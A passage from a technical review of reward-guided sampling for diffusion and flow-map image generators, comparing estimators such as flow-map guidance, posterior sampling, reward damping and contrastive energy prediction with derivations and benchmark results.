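| The posterior mean | 0.977 | 0.976 | 198 |
| The flow-map endpoint | 0.089 | 0.971 | 6 |

The mean reward was almost the same in all three cases, so it did not show that the first two had collapsed into small blobs. The reward was deliberately flat away from the ring, which is a hard case for the posterior mean.

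Sabour and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian data and a linear reward, the flow map gives the least variable weights of any linear prediction. But for data N(0, 1), their formula gives the posterior mean only about 20% more accumulated variance than the flow map, so the theorem doesn't explain a gap as large as the one in the ring experiment. In a test on handwritten digits, the flow map gave the most stable weights of the three with the drift above, but the least stable with three alternative drifts.

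### Results on image generators

For text-to-image generation, Sabour and colleagues drop the weights. At intervals the sampler keeps the candidates with the highest predicted reward, so it searches for good images rather than sampling the tilted distribution. On GenEval, this scored 0.79 with a four-step flow map. Four ordinary solver steps scored 0.75 with the same 1,400 network calls, and the posterior mean also scored 0.75, with 350 calls. A more accurate endpoint therefore helped even with the same number of network calls.

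On UniGenBench++, which uses a vision-language model to judge images from 600 prompts, flow-map guidance had only a small advantage over simple selection. The unguided model satisfied 61.8% of the criteria. Generating many images and keeping the best raised this to 73.8% with 11,520 calls. Guidance by the posterior mean reached 72.9% with the same number of calls, and guidance by a one-step flow map reached 74.9% with 3,840. Sabour and colleagues got the best overall result without guidance, by picking the best of many images from FLUX.1-schnell, a faster distilled model that trades variety for quality.

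A sharp endpoint may not give a useful gradient either. Sabour and colleagues added so little noise to an image that its neural reward barely changed, but the cosine similarity between the reward gradients with and without the noise was generally well below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction.

FMRG drops the large population of samples as well. Huang and colleagues ran it against other methods on one flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev:

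| Method | Network calls | GenEval accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 images | 128 | 0.758 | 13.1 |
| ReNO | 58 | 0.716 | 21.9 |
| FMTT | 1,400 | 0.771 | 337.5 |
| FMRG-J | 20 | 0.770 | 5.5 |
| FMRG-J | 100 | 0.800 | 24.8 |

FMRG-J matched FMTT with one-seventieth of the calls and in about one-sixtieth of the time. It was 2.4 times as fast as choosing the best of 32 images, a much simpler method, and slightly more accurate. The match with FMTT depends on the flow map, since Sabour and colleagues had reported 0.79 with their own. FMRG-J also starts with three paths here instead of one. It guides each from its own noise sample through about half of the guided steps, then continues with the one that has the highest predicted reward. GenEval counts correct images but doesn't measure their variety, so these scores would not show the loss of variance that the Gaussian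 analysis predicts.

In image restoration, FMRG can run with as few as three network calls. It saves calls by using each predicted endpoint twice, first to compute the reward gradient and then to take the next step, which moves part of the way along a straight line toward that endpoint. Without guidance this would be an inaccurate sampler, and Huang and colleagues rely on the reward gradient to correct the path. They report that FMRG-E at three and six calls matched or beat FlowDPS and FlowChef running with 2 to 10 times as many. They show the three-call results only as plotted curves and example images, and the scores in the previous section come from much longer runs. The time saving comes entirely from needing fewer calls, since with 30 calls each, FMRG-E took 4.85 seconds per image and FlowDPS took 4.86.

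Removing the text prompt widened FMRG's lead, because FlowDPS and FlowChef became much worse while FMRG barely changed. Without a prompt, more outcomes are possible at each noisy state, so the posterior mean blends more varied images. The wider gap would be expected if this blur causes much of the error in FlowDPS and FlowChef.

### Is the tilted distribution the right goal?

Huang and colleagues argue that guidance should seek a high reward while staying close to the model's own path, and that sampling the tilted distribution is the wrong goal for a fast deterministic generator. Methods that target the tilted distribution need many samples or crude approximations. On this view, the narrow outputs in the Gaussian example correctly solve a different problem.

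The argument is reasonable for someone who wants one good picture, but it fails for uses that need the right proportions of different outcomes, such as the scientific applications for which Sabour and colleagues keep their importance weights. It also doesn't justify all the errors of greedy guidance.

Greedy guidance can miss the optimum of its own control problem. In the earlier example, the data are at -1 and +1, with rewards of 0 and 1. If the sample starts from the noise value -0.1, a constant push of 0.2 over the first half of the path is enough to carry it to +1. With lambda = 1, the control penalty is 0.01 and the reward rises by 1, so the optimal controller would make this push. Under the greedy rule, the gradient is zero and the sample ends at -1. Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the same failure for well-separated Gaussian modes, where a distant mode has almost no influence on the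 guidance, however high its reward. FMRG's text-to-image runs partly compensate by using three starting samples, since at least one may start on the side with the higher reward.

The control problem also measures closeness in a questionable way. It penalizes a push of a given size equally at every time, but only a late push can move the output off the data. This is why the exact solution ended up five standard deviations out in the narrow direction. In the random control problem that leads to the tilted distribution, the penalty is relative to the noise level, which falls to zero at the end under the memoryless schedule, so late pushes are penalized very heavily. Early stopping imposes a similar restriction manually. FMRG works best with early stopping, which suggests that the stated objective is not quite what its users want.

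Dandapanthula and Boffi (Boffi also co-wrote FMRG) tested FMRG and an estimate of exact guidance from a single random outcome on FLUX.1-dev, with a reward for blue pixels. Both methods tinted the whole picture blue. An objective that includes only the reward and the size of the pushes has no term for how probable the finished picture is under the model, so a blue tint can be a good solution.

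## Averaging a few sampled outcomes

A deterministic path gives a single outcome for each noisy state, so it carries no information about how much the outcomes vary. The alternative is to draw k outcomes y_1, ..., y_k from the posterior and put their average into the value function:

V_t(x) ≈ log[(1/k) × sum over i of exp(lambda r(y_i))]

This is the plug-in estimate. Differentiating it gives the sum over rollouts from the first section,

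grad V_t(x) ≈ lambda × sum over i of w_i J_i^T grad r(y_i),

where the weights w_i are a softmax of the scaled rewards. LGD-MC uses the same formula with samples from a Gaussian. Here the samples come from the true posterior, so the estimate converges to exact guidance as k grows. In practice k is small, often 1, because each sample takes network calls and a backward pass.

### Why correct samples give a biased estimate

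The average of exp(lambda r) over k samples is unbiased, but the plug-in estimate takes its logarithm, and the logarithm of a fluctuating number is on average lower than the logarithm of its mean. Suppose a noisy state leads equally often to outcomes scoring 0 and 10, with lambda = 1. Its true value is 9.3, but the plug-in estimate averages 5.0 with one sample, 7.2 with two, 8.7 with four and 9.2 with eight. With few samples, some batches contain no 10 and give an estimate of 0. Other batches can't offset this, because their estimates are at most 10, only 0.7 above the true value.

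With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential and the estimate is lambda r(y_1). Its average is lambda E[r], the expected reward times lambda. Unlike posterior-mean guidance, the estimate scores a sampled outcome instead of an average one, but it still ignores how much the reward varies. Scoring a sampled outcome is enough to give the correct push of zero for data at -1 and +1 with equal rewards. For the quadratic reward in the running example, ignoring the variation was the only error in posterior-mean guidance, so a single correct sample gives no improvement.

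Taking more generation steps doesn't remove the bias. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, as the steps shrink, the randomness of the samples averages out along the path and the sampler follows the expected gradient estimate, which still contains the bias.

### Drawing posterior samples

GLASS Flows get posterior samples from an ordinary trained model by solving a second differential equation inside each generation step. The noisy state x is a measurement of the finished output with Gaussian noise. The inner process starts from fresh noise and builds up a second, independent measurement y, at its own time s. Two Gaussian measurements of the same thing combine into one better measurement, which is equivalent to a single noisy state at a later time t*:

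t*/(1 - t*) = sqrt[(t/(1 - t))^2 + (s/(1 - s))^2]

The trained network can already denoise such a state. The inner process therefore follows

dy/ds = (D_{t*}(z) - y) / (1 - s),

where z is a suitably weighted combination of x and y. At s = 0 the second measurement contains no information, so t* = t and z = x. At s = 1, y is a posterior sample. The result depends smoothly on x, so it has a Jacobian, but each sample takes several calls, and computing the Jacobian requires backpropagating through all of them.

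Meta Flow Maps compress the inner process into one network call. The network takes the time t, the noisy state x and a fresh noise vector, and returns a posterior sample that changes with the noise vector. Potaptchik and colleagues train it either by distilling the inner process or directly from data. To train from data, they give the network two independently noised copies of the same image, one as the fixed state and the other to denoise. Eight rollouts at each of 50 steps then take 400 calls, plus the backward passes, instead of the 10,000 calls estimated earlier.

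For 256 × 256 ImageNet images, the extra inputs increased the Meta Flow Map's network from 675 million to about 683 million parameters. Image quality was slightly worse, with a four-step FID of 1.97 compared with 1.51 for the deterministic flow map used to initialise it. The Meta Flow Map sampled the posterior better than GLASS Flows at every noise level and number of calls that Potaptchik and colleagues tried. When they estimated the value function with 200 samples from each method, the Meta Flow Map's estimates also correlated better than GLASS Flows' with estimates from 200 full random rollouts.

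Holderrieth and colleagues concurrently developed the same kind of one-call sampler, the Posterior Diamond Map, by distilling GLASS Flows. Their other design, the Weighted Diamond Map, needs no new training if a flow map already exists. It adds noise to x to take it back to an earlier time t', then jumps to the end with the ordinary flow map, so different noise gives different outcomes.

These outcomes don't follow the posterior. In the running example, with t = 0.5 and t' = 0.4, they have mean 1.11x and variance 0.38, while the posterior has mean x and variance 0.5. Treating them as posterior samples would make the push at x = 0 about 25% too strong, even with unlimited samples. Holderrieth and colleagues correct for this by importance weighting. The weight of an outcome z includes the reward; a plausibility term, -||x - t z||^2 / (2(1 - t)^2), which is low when x is an implausible noisy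 version of z; and terms that depend on the added noise and the score. They also add a matching plausibility term and a score correction to the gradient. With all of these terms, the estimate converges to exact guidance.

The version for large image generators computes the weights from the reward alone, because the added terms grow with the number of pixels and would overwhelm the reward. The gradient still includes all three terms, each rescaled to length one before they are added. More samples make this estimate steadier, but it does not converge to exact guidance.

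### One sample in the Gaussian case

For Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the k = 1 sampler in closed form. In the running example, the outputs follow

N(1.08a, 0.135) instead of N(2a/3, 1/3).

This is the same distribution that posterior-mean guidance gave. Its mean is past the reward's peak, and its variance is 40% of the correct value. In general, for data with variance v, the variance after steering is v exp(-2 lambda v), while the tilted distribution's variance is v/(1 + 2 lambda v). The mean overshoots the peak once lambda v exceeds about 0.85.

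The outcome fits the definition of reward hacking. The one-sample method gets an average reward of -0.19, compared with -1.33 under the tilted distribution, but its KL divergence from the original model is 5.8 instead of 2.2. At lambda = 1 the objective is reward minus divergence, which is -6.0 for the one-sample method and -3.5 for exact guidance. The reward function is correct and the model is perfect, so the whole loss comes from the estimator.

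### How much more samples help

Dandapanthula and Boffi also bound how much a larger k can change the output. They prove that if the k-sample and one-sample samplers start from the same noise, their outputs are always at most a constant times sqrt(log k) apart. The constant does not depend on the dimension.

The logarithm comes from the softmax-weighted average. Write each sample as y_i = D + s e_i, where e_i is standard Gaussian noise. Extra samples can only change the push through the weighted average of the e_i, which can't exceed the largest e_i. The largest of k Gaussian draws grows very slowly with k, averaging 1.4 for k = 8, 2.3 for k = 64 and 3.2 for k = 1,000.

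Exact guidance may need a much larger value. At t = 0.2 and x = 0 with a = 3, exact guidance corresponds to an average e of 2.0, which is impossible with fewer than about 30 samples. With a = 10, it corresponds to an average e of 6.7, and billions of samples would not be enough.

Adding up the largest possible correction along the whole path gives, for lambda = 1, a limit on how far k samples can move any output: 0.77 times the expected largest of k Gaussian draws. The mean has to move back by 0.41a. This sets a minimum for k:

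| Reward peak a, in standard deviations of the data | Samples needed per step, at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12 |
| 5 | about 160 |
| 10 | more than 1 million |

The number of samples required grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the data and the reward's peak. Dandapanthula and Boffi's statement that exponentially many samples are needed therefore applies mainly to rewards that peak far from the data. If the peak is close to the data, a handful of samples may be enough.

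Potaptchik and colleagues appear to prove a more optimistic bound on the distance between the steered outputs and the tilted distribution. With k samples at each step, the bound falls as 1/k, apart from a separate error due to step size. The two results are compatible because the 1/k theorem assumes that the reward and its gradient are bounded, which rules out the quadratic reward. The theorem also assumes that the noise level is bounded above and away from zero, and the memoryless schedule violates this at both ends.

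More importantly, the constant in the 1/k rate grows exponentially with the dimension. The proof expands a ratio of two averages, and the leading error depends on v/k, where v is the relative variance of exp(lambda r), meaning its variance divided by its squared mean. For the running example at t = 0.2 and x = 0, v is about 15, so the 1/k rate becomes informative once k is well above 15. If the reward's peak is three standard deviations away in each of ten independent directions, v is about 10^12. The 1/k rate still holds for large enough k, but for any practical k the logarithmic bound is the better guide.

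### Damping the reward

In the Gaussian case, the bias has a cheap remedy. The average one-sample push is -2 lambda D' (D - a), and the exact push is the same expression divided by 1 + 2 lambda s^2. Replacing lambda with

lambda_t = lambda / (1 + 2 lambda s^2)

therefore gives exact guidance from a single sample. The posterior variance s^2 is v (1 - t)^2 / ((1 - t)^2 + t^2 v) for data of variance v, so the schedule starts at lambda/(1 + 2 lambda v) and rises to lambda at the end. Simply choosing a smaller constant lambda can't do the same job, since no single value corrects both the mean and the variance.

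Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. Its derivation assumes Gaussian data with the same variance in every direction, the memoryless schedule and the reward -||x_1 - a||^2. Each assumption matters:

- If the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the correct divisors at t = 0.5 are 2.00 and 1.02, and one schedule can't supply both.
- The 2 in the formula is the curvature of the quadratic reward. A reward with half the curvature needs 1 + lambda s^2, and a linear reward needs no damping at all.
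- Real data have no single variance, so in practice the user tunes v like any other setting.

The schedule also doesn't carry over to the deterministic flow-map guidance of the previous section. The push there has one part that depends on the state and another that depends on the target, and the two need different corrections even for the simplest Gaussian.

Damping works well on low-dimensional problems. For a Gaussian with variance 0.5 and lambda = 3, the one-sample method should give a variance of 0.025 instead of the tilted distribution's 0.125. The simulated samples collapsed as predicted, and damping restored the spread. It also restored the spread for mixtures of two Gaussians with correlated coordinates, unequal weights or off-centre components, although the theory doesn't cover mixtures. With a double-well reward, which has two peaks, damping gave only a partial correction.

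### Choosing between distant modes

The second failure is that the plug-in estimate can split samples between clusters in the wrong proportions. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider data in two equally common Gaussian clusters, one on each side of zero, and a reward that is higher by R for positive outputs. The tilted distribution puts a share of 1/(1 + exp(-lambda R)) on the positive side, but with the plug-in estimate the share stays at 1/2 for any finite k. The reward is flat except for the jump at zero, so grad r is zero at practically every sample, and so is the weighted average of these gradients.

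Best-of-n sampling gets around this without any gradient. It generates n outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest reward, which is on the wrong side only if all n are:

share on the better side = 1 - 2^(-n)

In a test with clusters at -5 and +5 and a target share of 99.3%, one-sample guidance gave 50.2%. Best-of-2 gave 74.0%, best-of-4 93.1%, and best-of-8 99.6%, which is above the target. The best-of-n share is about 1 - 2^(-n), which doesn't depend on lambda, so best-of-n matches the tilted distribution only for a particular n. For a weak reward with a target share of 73%, best-of-2 is about right and best-of-8 badly overshoots.

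The theorem depends more on the jump in the reward than on the number of samples. Even infinitely many samples would give a zero gradient here, because differentiating each sample's reward misses the jump. Estimators that only compare reward values don't have this problem. Dandapanthula and Boffi argue that smooth rewards lead to the same failure, since a sample usually lands in the cluster nearest the current state and a distant cluster contributes almost nothing. Their argument holds late in generation but is less convincing early on, when the posterior still covers both clusters.

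In the earlier example with narrow clusters at -1 and +1 and a reward rising linearly between them, the one-sample gradient, averaged over all possible draws, equals the DPS gradient, so on average the method pushes toward the better cluster. But nearly all of this average comes from very rare draws that land between the clusters, where a small change in x moves the outcome a long way. A sampler that takes 50 steps with one draw each will usually get none of these draws.

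Experiments with smooth rewards give correspondingly mixed results. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's test with a bell-shaped reward centred near one cluster, one-sample guidance favoured that cluster. On a checkerboard, with data spread evenly over 18 separate squares and a bell-shaped reward centred on one point, one-sample guidance moved too few outputs toward the reward. The total variance of the outputs was 1.93 with one sample and 1.40 with eight, compared with 0.46 for the tilted distribution. The plug-in estimate left the outputs too spread out, the opposite of its error in the single-Gaussian case. Combining damping with best-of-n came closer to the tilted distribution.

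The most favourable results come from Potaptchik and colleagues, who steered a Meta Flow Map toward known mixtures. Their two-dimensional test used three equally common Gaussian clusters and a noisy linear measurement. By Bayes' rule, the clusters' correct shares given that measurement are about 57%, 37% and 6%. They compared the Meta Flow Map with posterior-mean guidance (DPS) and with the Twisted Diffusion Sampler, a particle method that reweights and resamples 4,096 partly generated outputs. With only two to four posterior samples per step, the Meta Flow Map was closer to the correct distribution than either. DPS put far too many outputs in the largest cluster. More samples helped a good deal, and with 128 per step the sliced Wasserstein distance to the correct distribution was 0.51, compared with 2.49 without steering.

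They then steered a generator of handwritten digits toward outputs that were 10% 1s, 10% 3s, 20% 5s, 20% 7s and 40% 9s. DPS again produced too many of the most common digit, while the Meta Flow Map approached the correct shares as the number of samples increased. A finite number of samples can therefore shift the balance between modes when the reward is smooth, but the checkerboard shows that this is not guaranteed.

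### Scores on image generators

On ImageNet, Potaptchik and colleagues steered images of tabby cats with each of three learned preference models, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. They gave the preference models a prompt asking for a high-quality photograph of a tabby cat. With one posterior sample per step, the steered images scored higher on average than the best of 1,000 unsteered ones. By their counting rules, with 250 generation steps, steering took 1,250 evaluations per image, and picking the best of 1,000 took 251,000.

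This saving is partly due to the baseline. Best-of-n is inefficient at reaching high scores because the expected best score grows as slowly as the largest of n Gaussian draws. The baseline also used 250 steps per candidate, although the same network can generate good images in four. At four steps, best-of-1,000 would take 5,000 evaluations, still four times as many as steering. Potaptchik and colleagues had to rescale the steering gradients because they were so large, so the steering strength no longer followed the formula. The result shows that the gradient points in a useful direction, but it can't show that the images follow the tilted distribution.

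Holderrieth and colleagues tested Weighted Diamond Maps on a flow map distilled from FLUX.1-dev, using a reward that combined four preference and text-matching models. They generated images in 25 steps and steered at 10 of them.

| Method | GenEval accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered flow map | 0.57 | 11 |
| Flow-map guidance (one deterministic endpoint) | 0.737 | 46 |
| Best of 64 images | 0.748 | 703 |
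| Weighted Diamond Map, 64 samples per guided step | 0.785 | 483 |

The last two methods are closer in network calls: best-of-64 uses 1,600 and the Diamond Map uses 1,305. Flow-map guidance takes about a tenth of the Diamond Map's time, but its results peaked and then got worse with more steps, while the Diamond Map kept improving with more samples.

Holderrieth and colleagues attribute this improvement to a more accurate estimate of the steering gradient. Selection may also contribute, because every method returned the highest-reward image among all the endpoints it had computed. Ten guided steps with 64 samples each produce 640 endpoints to choose from, compared with 64 for best-of-64. An experiment that held the number of candidates fixed would separate the two effects. FMRG-J scored slightly higher in about a twentieth of the time, although on a different set-up.

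Adding too little noise left the sampled outcomes nearly identical, while adding too much reduced quality, especially when the sampler steered at nearly every step. On SANA-Sprint, a smaller generator that produces an image in 0.2 seconds, the best trade-off used only four samples. The Diamond Map raised the generator's GenEval accuracy from 0.70 to 0.83 in 10 seconds, while best-of-n reached 0.79 in 15 seconds.

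Posterior Diamond Maps, which sample the true posterior, have so far been tested on a smaller scale. When enlarging ImageNet images by a factor of 32, they gave a better trade-off between quality and computation than DPS or a deterministic flow map. Spending extra calls on more posterior samples kept improving the results, whereas spending them on more generation steps soon stopped helping.

### How much reward hacking the estimator explains

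Dandapanthula and Boffi argue that reward hacking arises from the plug-in estimate, whereas researchers have usually blamed flaws in learned reward models or biases from training. They prove this for Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, where the estimate is the only source of error. They offer images from FLUX.1-dev as evidence that the same mechanism operates in practice.

One-sample guidance with a reward for blue pixels turned a painting of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue picture without the artist or the candles. With a reward for brightness in one corner, it removed a welder. With ImageReward, it did not produce the split scene of a miner above and below ground described in the prompt. Damped guidance kept these elements and still raised the reward. It did about as well as guidance with eight samples per step, using an eighth as much computation for sampling.

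The difference is hard to attribute to the plug-in bias. The first two rewards are averages of pixel values, so they are linear in the image. For a linear reward and Gaussian data, the one-sample push is exact and needs no damping under the theory. FLUX's sampler adjusts a compressed code rather than pixels, however, so these rewards are not quite linear in what it adjusts. Dandapanthula and Boffi also rescaled every gradient to length one before applying lambda. In their isotropic Gaussian analysis, the error is entirely in the length of the push, so this rescaling removes it.

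The damped and undamped runs also used different strengths. With lambda = 100 and a tuned standard deviation of 0.1, lambda_t stays between 33 and 34 throughout the first half of generation. The sampler steered at only five steps, starting from the second of 28. If those steps were consecutive, damping was almost the same as using a constant lambda of 33.

| Subject | Undamped lambda | Lower-strength comparison | Damped lambda, early steps |
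|---|---|---|---|
| Welder, fox, miner | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Artist | 50 | 30 | 33 |
| Archaeologist | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| Outdoor market | 50 | 30 | 67 |

The damped run pushed less than the undamped one in every case except the market, and one would expect any weakening of the reward to produce a more faithful picture. The market is the most interesting case because damping pushed harder there and improved the colour more evenly, but it is only one prompt. Each condition had four images, and fidelity was not measured numerically.

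In another experiment, the reward was a vision-language model's confidence that a neon sign clearly showed the word "ECLIPSE". Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the undamped guidance as hacking this reward, but it lowered the score it was meant to raise:

| Method | Average confidence, one image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Guided, one sample | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Guided, eight samples | 0.78 | 0.91 |
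| Guided, damped | 0.83 | 0.91 |

A sampler that exploits a reward should score higher on it, so this looks more like a poor gradient than reward hacking. The single-image scores have uncertainties of up to 0.10, and all four methods score about the same at best-of-16. For this prompt, nearly all the improvement came from choosing among finished images, with or without guidance.

Nobody has computed the tilted distribution for FLUX, so we don't know how blue the correct samples would be. At lambda = 100, raising a picture's average blueness by 0.1 multiplies its odds by e^10, or about 22,000, so exact guidance might also produce very blue pictures. If a reward model overrates a strange image by half a unit and lambda is 50, the error multiplies that image's odds by e^25, or about 7 × 10^10, even under exact guidance. Only a better reward or a smaller lambda would prevent this.

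Scoring the outputs with a different reward model can reveal such flaws. Potaptchik and colleagues did this for their steered cat images and found that steering with one preference model didn't lower the scores from the other two, and often raised them. Images steered with HPSv2 or PickScore also beat best-of-1,000 on the other of those two models. So guidance with few samples doesn't always exploit the reward it uses. But all three models learned from human preferences between generated images, so they may miss the same flaws.

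## Estimating guidance without differentiating the sampler

The plug-in estimate requires the reward's derivative at every sampled outcome and a backward pass through the network that drew the sample. Many rewards have no useful derivative. The size of a picture's JPEG file is a whole number of bytes, a molecular docking program returns only a score, and a person comparing two pictures can only say which is better. With such rewards, a method can still compare the values of different outcomes.

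### Guidance as a weighted average

The derivative of an average over the posterior can act on the posterior's density instead of on the reward. For any function f of the finished output,

grad_x E[f(x_1) | x_t = x] = E[f(x_1) grad_x log p(x_1 | x) | x_t = x],

because the gradient of a density equals the density times the gradient of its logarithm. This is the score-function identity, which reinforcement learning calls REINFORCE. It never differentiates f.

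The model already supplies the new factor. By Bayes' rule, log p(x_1 | x) = log p(x | x_1) + log p_1(x_1) - log p_t(x). The first term is a Gaussian with gradient (t x_1 - x)/(1 - t)^2, the second does not depend on x, and the gradient of the third is the score, (t D - x)/(1 - t)^2. Subtracting leaves

grad_x log p(x_1 | x) = t (x_1 - D)/(1 - t)^2.

Now set f = exp(lambda r) and divide by its average:

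grad V_t(x) = t/(1 - t)^2 × (m - D)

Here m is the reward-weighted average of the possible outcomes. Exact guidance replaces the posterior mean D with m, which changes the velocity from (D - x)/(1 - t) to (m - x)/(1 - t). With k posterior samples y_i, the estimate of m is the sum of w_i y_i, where the w_i are the same softmax weights as in the plug-in estimate.

This estimate can steer between separate modes, because a batch that contains samples from both can be used to compare their rewards. In the example with data at -1 and +1 and rewards of 0 and 1, the exact gradient is 0.56 and a deterministic flow map gives zero. The weighted average has a mean of 0.35 with two samples and 0.52 with eight.

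But the estimate is biased toward no steering. With one sample, the weight is 1 whatever the reward, so the push is noise that averages to zero. In the running Gaussian example, the plug-in estimate with one sample instead pushes too hard.

Takakura and colleagues measured the bias of REINFORCE estimates for data from N(0, 1), with the linear reward r(x_1) = x_1, lambda = 5 and t = 0.5. In this case the exact gradient is 5 and the plug-in estimate is unbiased. They drew 512 REINFORCE estimates at each of 128 noisy states, with k between 1 and 32, and found a large bias.

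A weighted average cannot exceed its largest sample, as the previous section explained, so the error has a minimum size. The correct m lies 3.5 posterior standard deviations above D, but the largest of k Gaussian draws averages only 1.4 standard deviations above D for k = 8 and 2.1 for k = 32. On average, the estimate therefore falls short of the distance from D to m by at least 60% with eight samples and 41% with 32. The largest draw averages 3.5 when k is about 3,000.

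### DOIT

*Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the identity to one generation step instead of the whole posterior. Its method, DOIT, simulates M rollouts from the current state. The first step of each rollout is drawn from a Gaussian with a known density, so DOIT differentiates the log-density of that step and weights the result by exp(lambda r), where r is the reward at the end of the rollout. It doesn't differentiate the rest of the rollout.

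This method can be inaccurate when the steps are short, because the noise in one step is then only weakly related to the finished output and the formula divides by that noise's small standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues' error bound grows as the step's variance shrinks. The bound falls as M^(-1/6), where M is the number of rollouts, so halving the guaranteed mean squared error takes 64 times as many rollouts. They also set a minimum for the estimated average of exp(lambda r), because the ratio would otherwise become very large at states from which high rewards are rare. They list rare high rewards as the method's main limitation.

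Full rollouts require a lot of compute, so the practical version takes M different next states and predicts a finished output from each. Reusing the score that the network has already computed avoids extra network calls, but it means the M predictions differ only by rescaled step noise. Comparing their rewards therefore estimates the slope of a slightly smoothed reward near the posterior mean, which reintroduces the bias of scoring an average outcome.

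On Stable Diffusion v1.5, with a learned aesthetic score as the reward, the shortcut did as well as full simulation:

| | Mean aesthetic score | Seconds per image, without reward evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 6.37 | 1.3 |
| DOIT, shortcut | 6.73 | 1.7 |
| DOIT, full rollouts | 6.71 | 39.6 |

Both guided runs multiplied the estimated push by 6. This is consistent with the estimate being too weak, but it also means the formula no longer sets the steering strength. The scores are therefore not evidence that the outputs follow the tilted distribution. *D-DOIT* (2026) extends the method to discrete diffusion.

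### Comparing pairs of outputs

A finite difference estimates a slope by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) use this idea for fine-tuning in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*. They generate two images from the same starting noise, adding a little fresh noise along the way so that the layout stays similar but details differ. They then multiply the difference between the images, Δx, by the difference between their rewards, ΔR. The product always points from the worse image toward the better one, and training shifts the velocity in that direction at every step along both paths.

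To see what this product measures, consider a simpler version that perturbs one noisy state x by Gaussian noise e with variance v and follows both deterministic paths to the end. For small perturbations the outputs differ by J e, where J is the Jacobian of the flow map. Averaging over e gives

E[ΔR Δx] ≈ v J J^T grad R_s,

where R_s is the reward averaged over a Gaussian with covariance v J J^T around the unperturbed output. The step uses Stein's lemma, which converts the average of a function times Gaussian noise into the noise's covariance times the average gradient.

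The averaging in R_s turns a reward with jumps into a smooth one. J^T is the factor that backpropagation through the sampler would give. The additional J comes from recording the change in the output instead of the perturbation that caused it. McAllister and colleagues call this a distortion but argue that the result still points uphill, because J is usually close to a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

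For Gaussian data, the extra factor improves the update by turning it into the direction of exact guidance. Exact guidance for a linear reward shifts the predicted output by lambda times the posterior covariance times the reward's gradient, and J J^T equals that covariance divided by (1 - t)^2. In the example with data variances of 1 and 0.01, J at t = 0.25 is 1.26 in the wide direction and 0.13 in the narrow one. Their squares differ by a factor of 90, as do the two posterior variances.

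McAllister and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a combination of PickScore and a vision-language model's judgement of whether the picture matched its prompt. They then measured prompt alignment on a separate benchmark, OneIG-Bench:

| Update direction | After 200 epochs | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| ΔR Δx, with Δx rescaled | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| The same without rescaling | 79.7 | 80.8 |
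| Gradient of the reward at the output | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| That gradient backpropagated through the sampler | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method | 71.1 | 79.6 |

Using the reward's true gradient did not help, and backpropagating it through the sampling steps made the results much worse. The most likely cause is the instability of the long product of Jacobians, discussed in the first section, although the experiment does not separate this from other effects of the change. The practical method also departs from the derivation by adding noise throughout the path and using one direction for all 40 steps.

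The method needed one-nineteenth of Flow-GRPO's GPU time to reach the same combined reward, partly because the official Flow-GRPO code has large overheads. At equal reward, diversity fell by about the same amount with both methods. Both ran without the penalty for departing from the original model, so neither targeted a tilted distribution.

The method needs only comparisons, so a person can supply them. One of its developers judged 3,200 pairs of images over about four hours, and the model trained on those choices alone. McAllister and colleagues show sample images from that run but report no scores.

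### What a reward network learns

Another way to avoid differentiating the sampler is to train a network f(x_t, t) to predict the reward of a data sample x_1 from x_t, a noisy version of that sample. During generation, one backward pass through f gives the guidance. The heavy computation happens once, before generation.

The usual squared-error loss gives the wrong function. As with the velocity in ordinary training, the best prediction is an average, here the mean reward:

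f(x, t) = E[r(x_1) | x_t = x]

The value function, log E[exp(lambda r(x_1)) | x_t = x], also depends on how much the reward varies. More data or a larger network will not remove this difference, because the loss trains the network to predict the mean reward. In the running example, the network's gradient multiplied by lambda equals the posterior-mean push, so it is too strong by the same factor.

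Training the network to predict exp(lambda r) would be correct in principle, since the logarithm of its output would be the value function. But if lambda is 50 and two outputs differ in reward by 1, their targets differ by a factor of e^50, so a few samples would dominate the loss.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train on comparisons within a group instead. One training step works as follows:

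1. Draw K data samples, compute their rewards, and add the same level of noise to all of them.
2. Let the network assign a number f_i to each noisy sample, and convert the K numbers to probabilities with a softmax.
3. Minimise the sum of -exp(lambda r_i) × log(probability i).

The network takes only the noisy samples as input, so each factor exp(lambda r_i) in the loss averages to its posterior mean, exp(V_t). The expected loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to these means, which requires f to equal V_t plus a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. With unlimited data and network capacity, this gives exact guidance for any K above 1.

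The weights can still be enormous, so in practice Lu and colleagues divide them by their sum over the group. This stabilizes training but biases the result for finite K. For example, with K = 2, the better sample gets a weight near 1 whether its lambda r is 10 or 100 higher than the other sample's. The bias vanishes as K grows, but a larger K requires more memory and computation per training step.

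Each new reward or value of lambda needs a new guidance network. Lu and colleagues trained three networks to steer images toward red, green or blue. Their main application was choosing actions for simulated robots based on recorded behaviour. This required a diffusion model of the recorded actions, a network that estimates an action's long-term reward, and the guidance network. The recordings contain only one action per situation, so they also had to generate K artificial actions for each situation.

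On the locomotion tasks of D4RL, a standard offline reinforcement learning benchmark, the contrastive method averaged 86.6. Diffuser, which uses squared-error guidance, averaged 75.3, but it differs in other ways too. A two-dimensional comparison better isolates the effect of the training target, and there the contrastive network was more accurate than squared-error or posterior-mean guidance, especially under strong steering. On ImageNet classes at 128 × 128 pixels, it roughly matched a noise-trained classifier, with an FID of 3.17 against the classifier's 2.97. The classifier doesn't have the bias of squared-error guidance, because predicting class probabilities already requires averaging them over the posterior.

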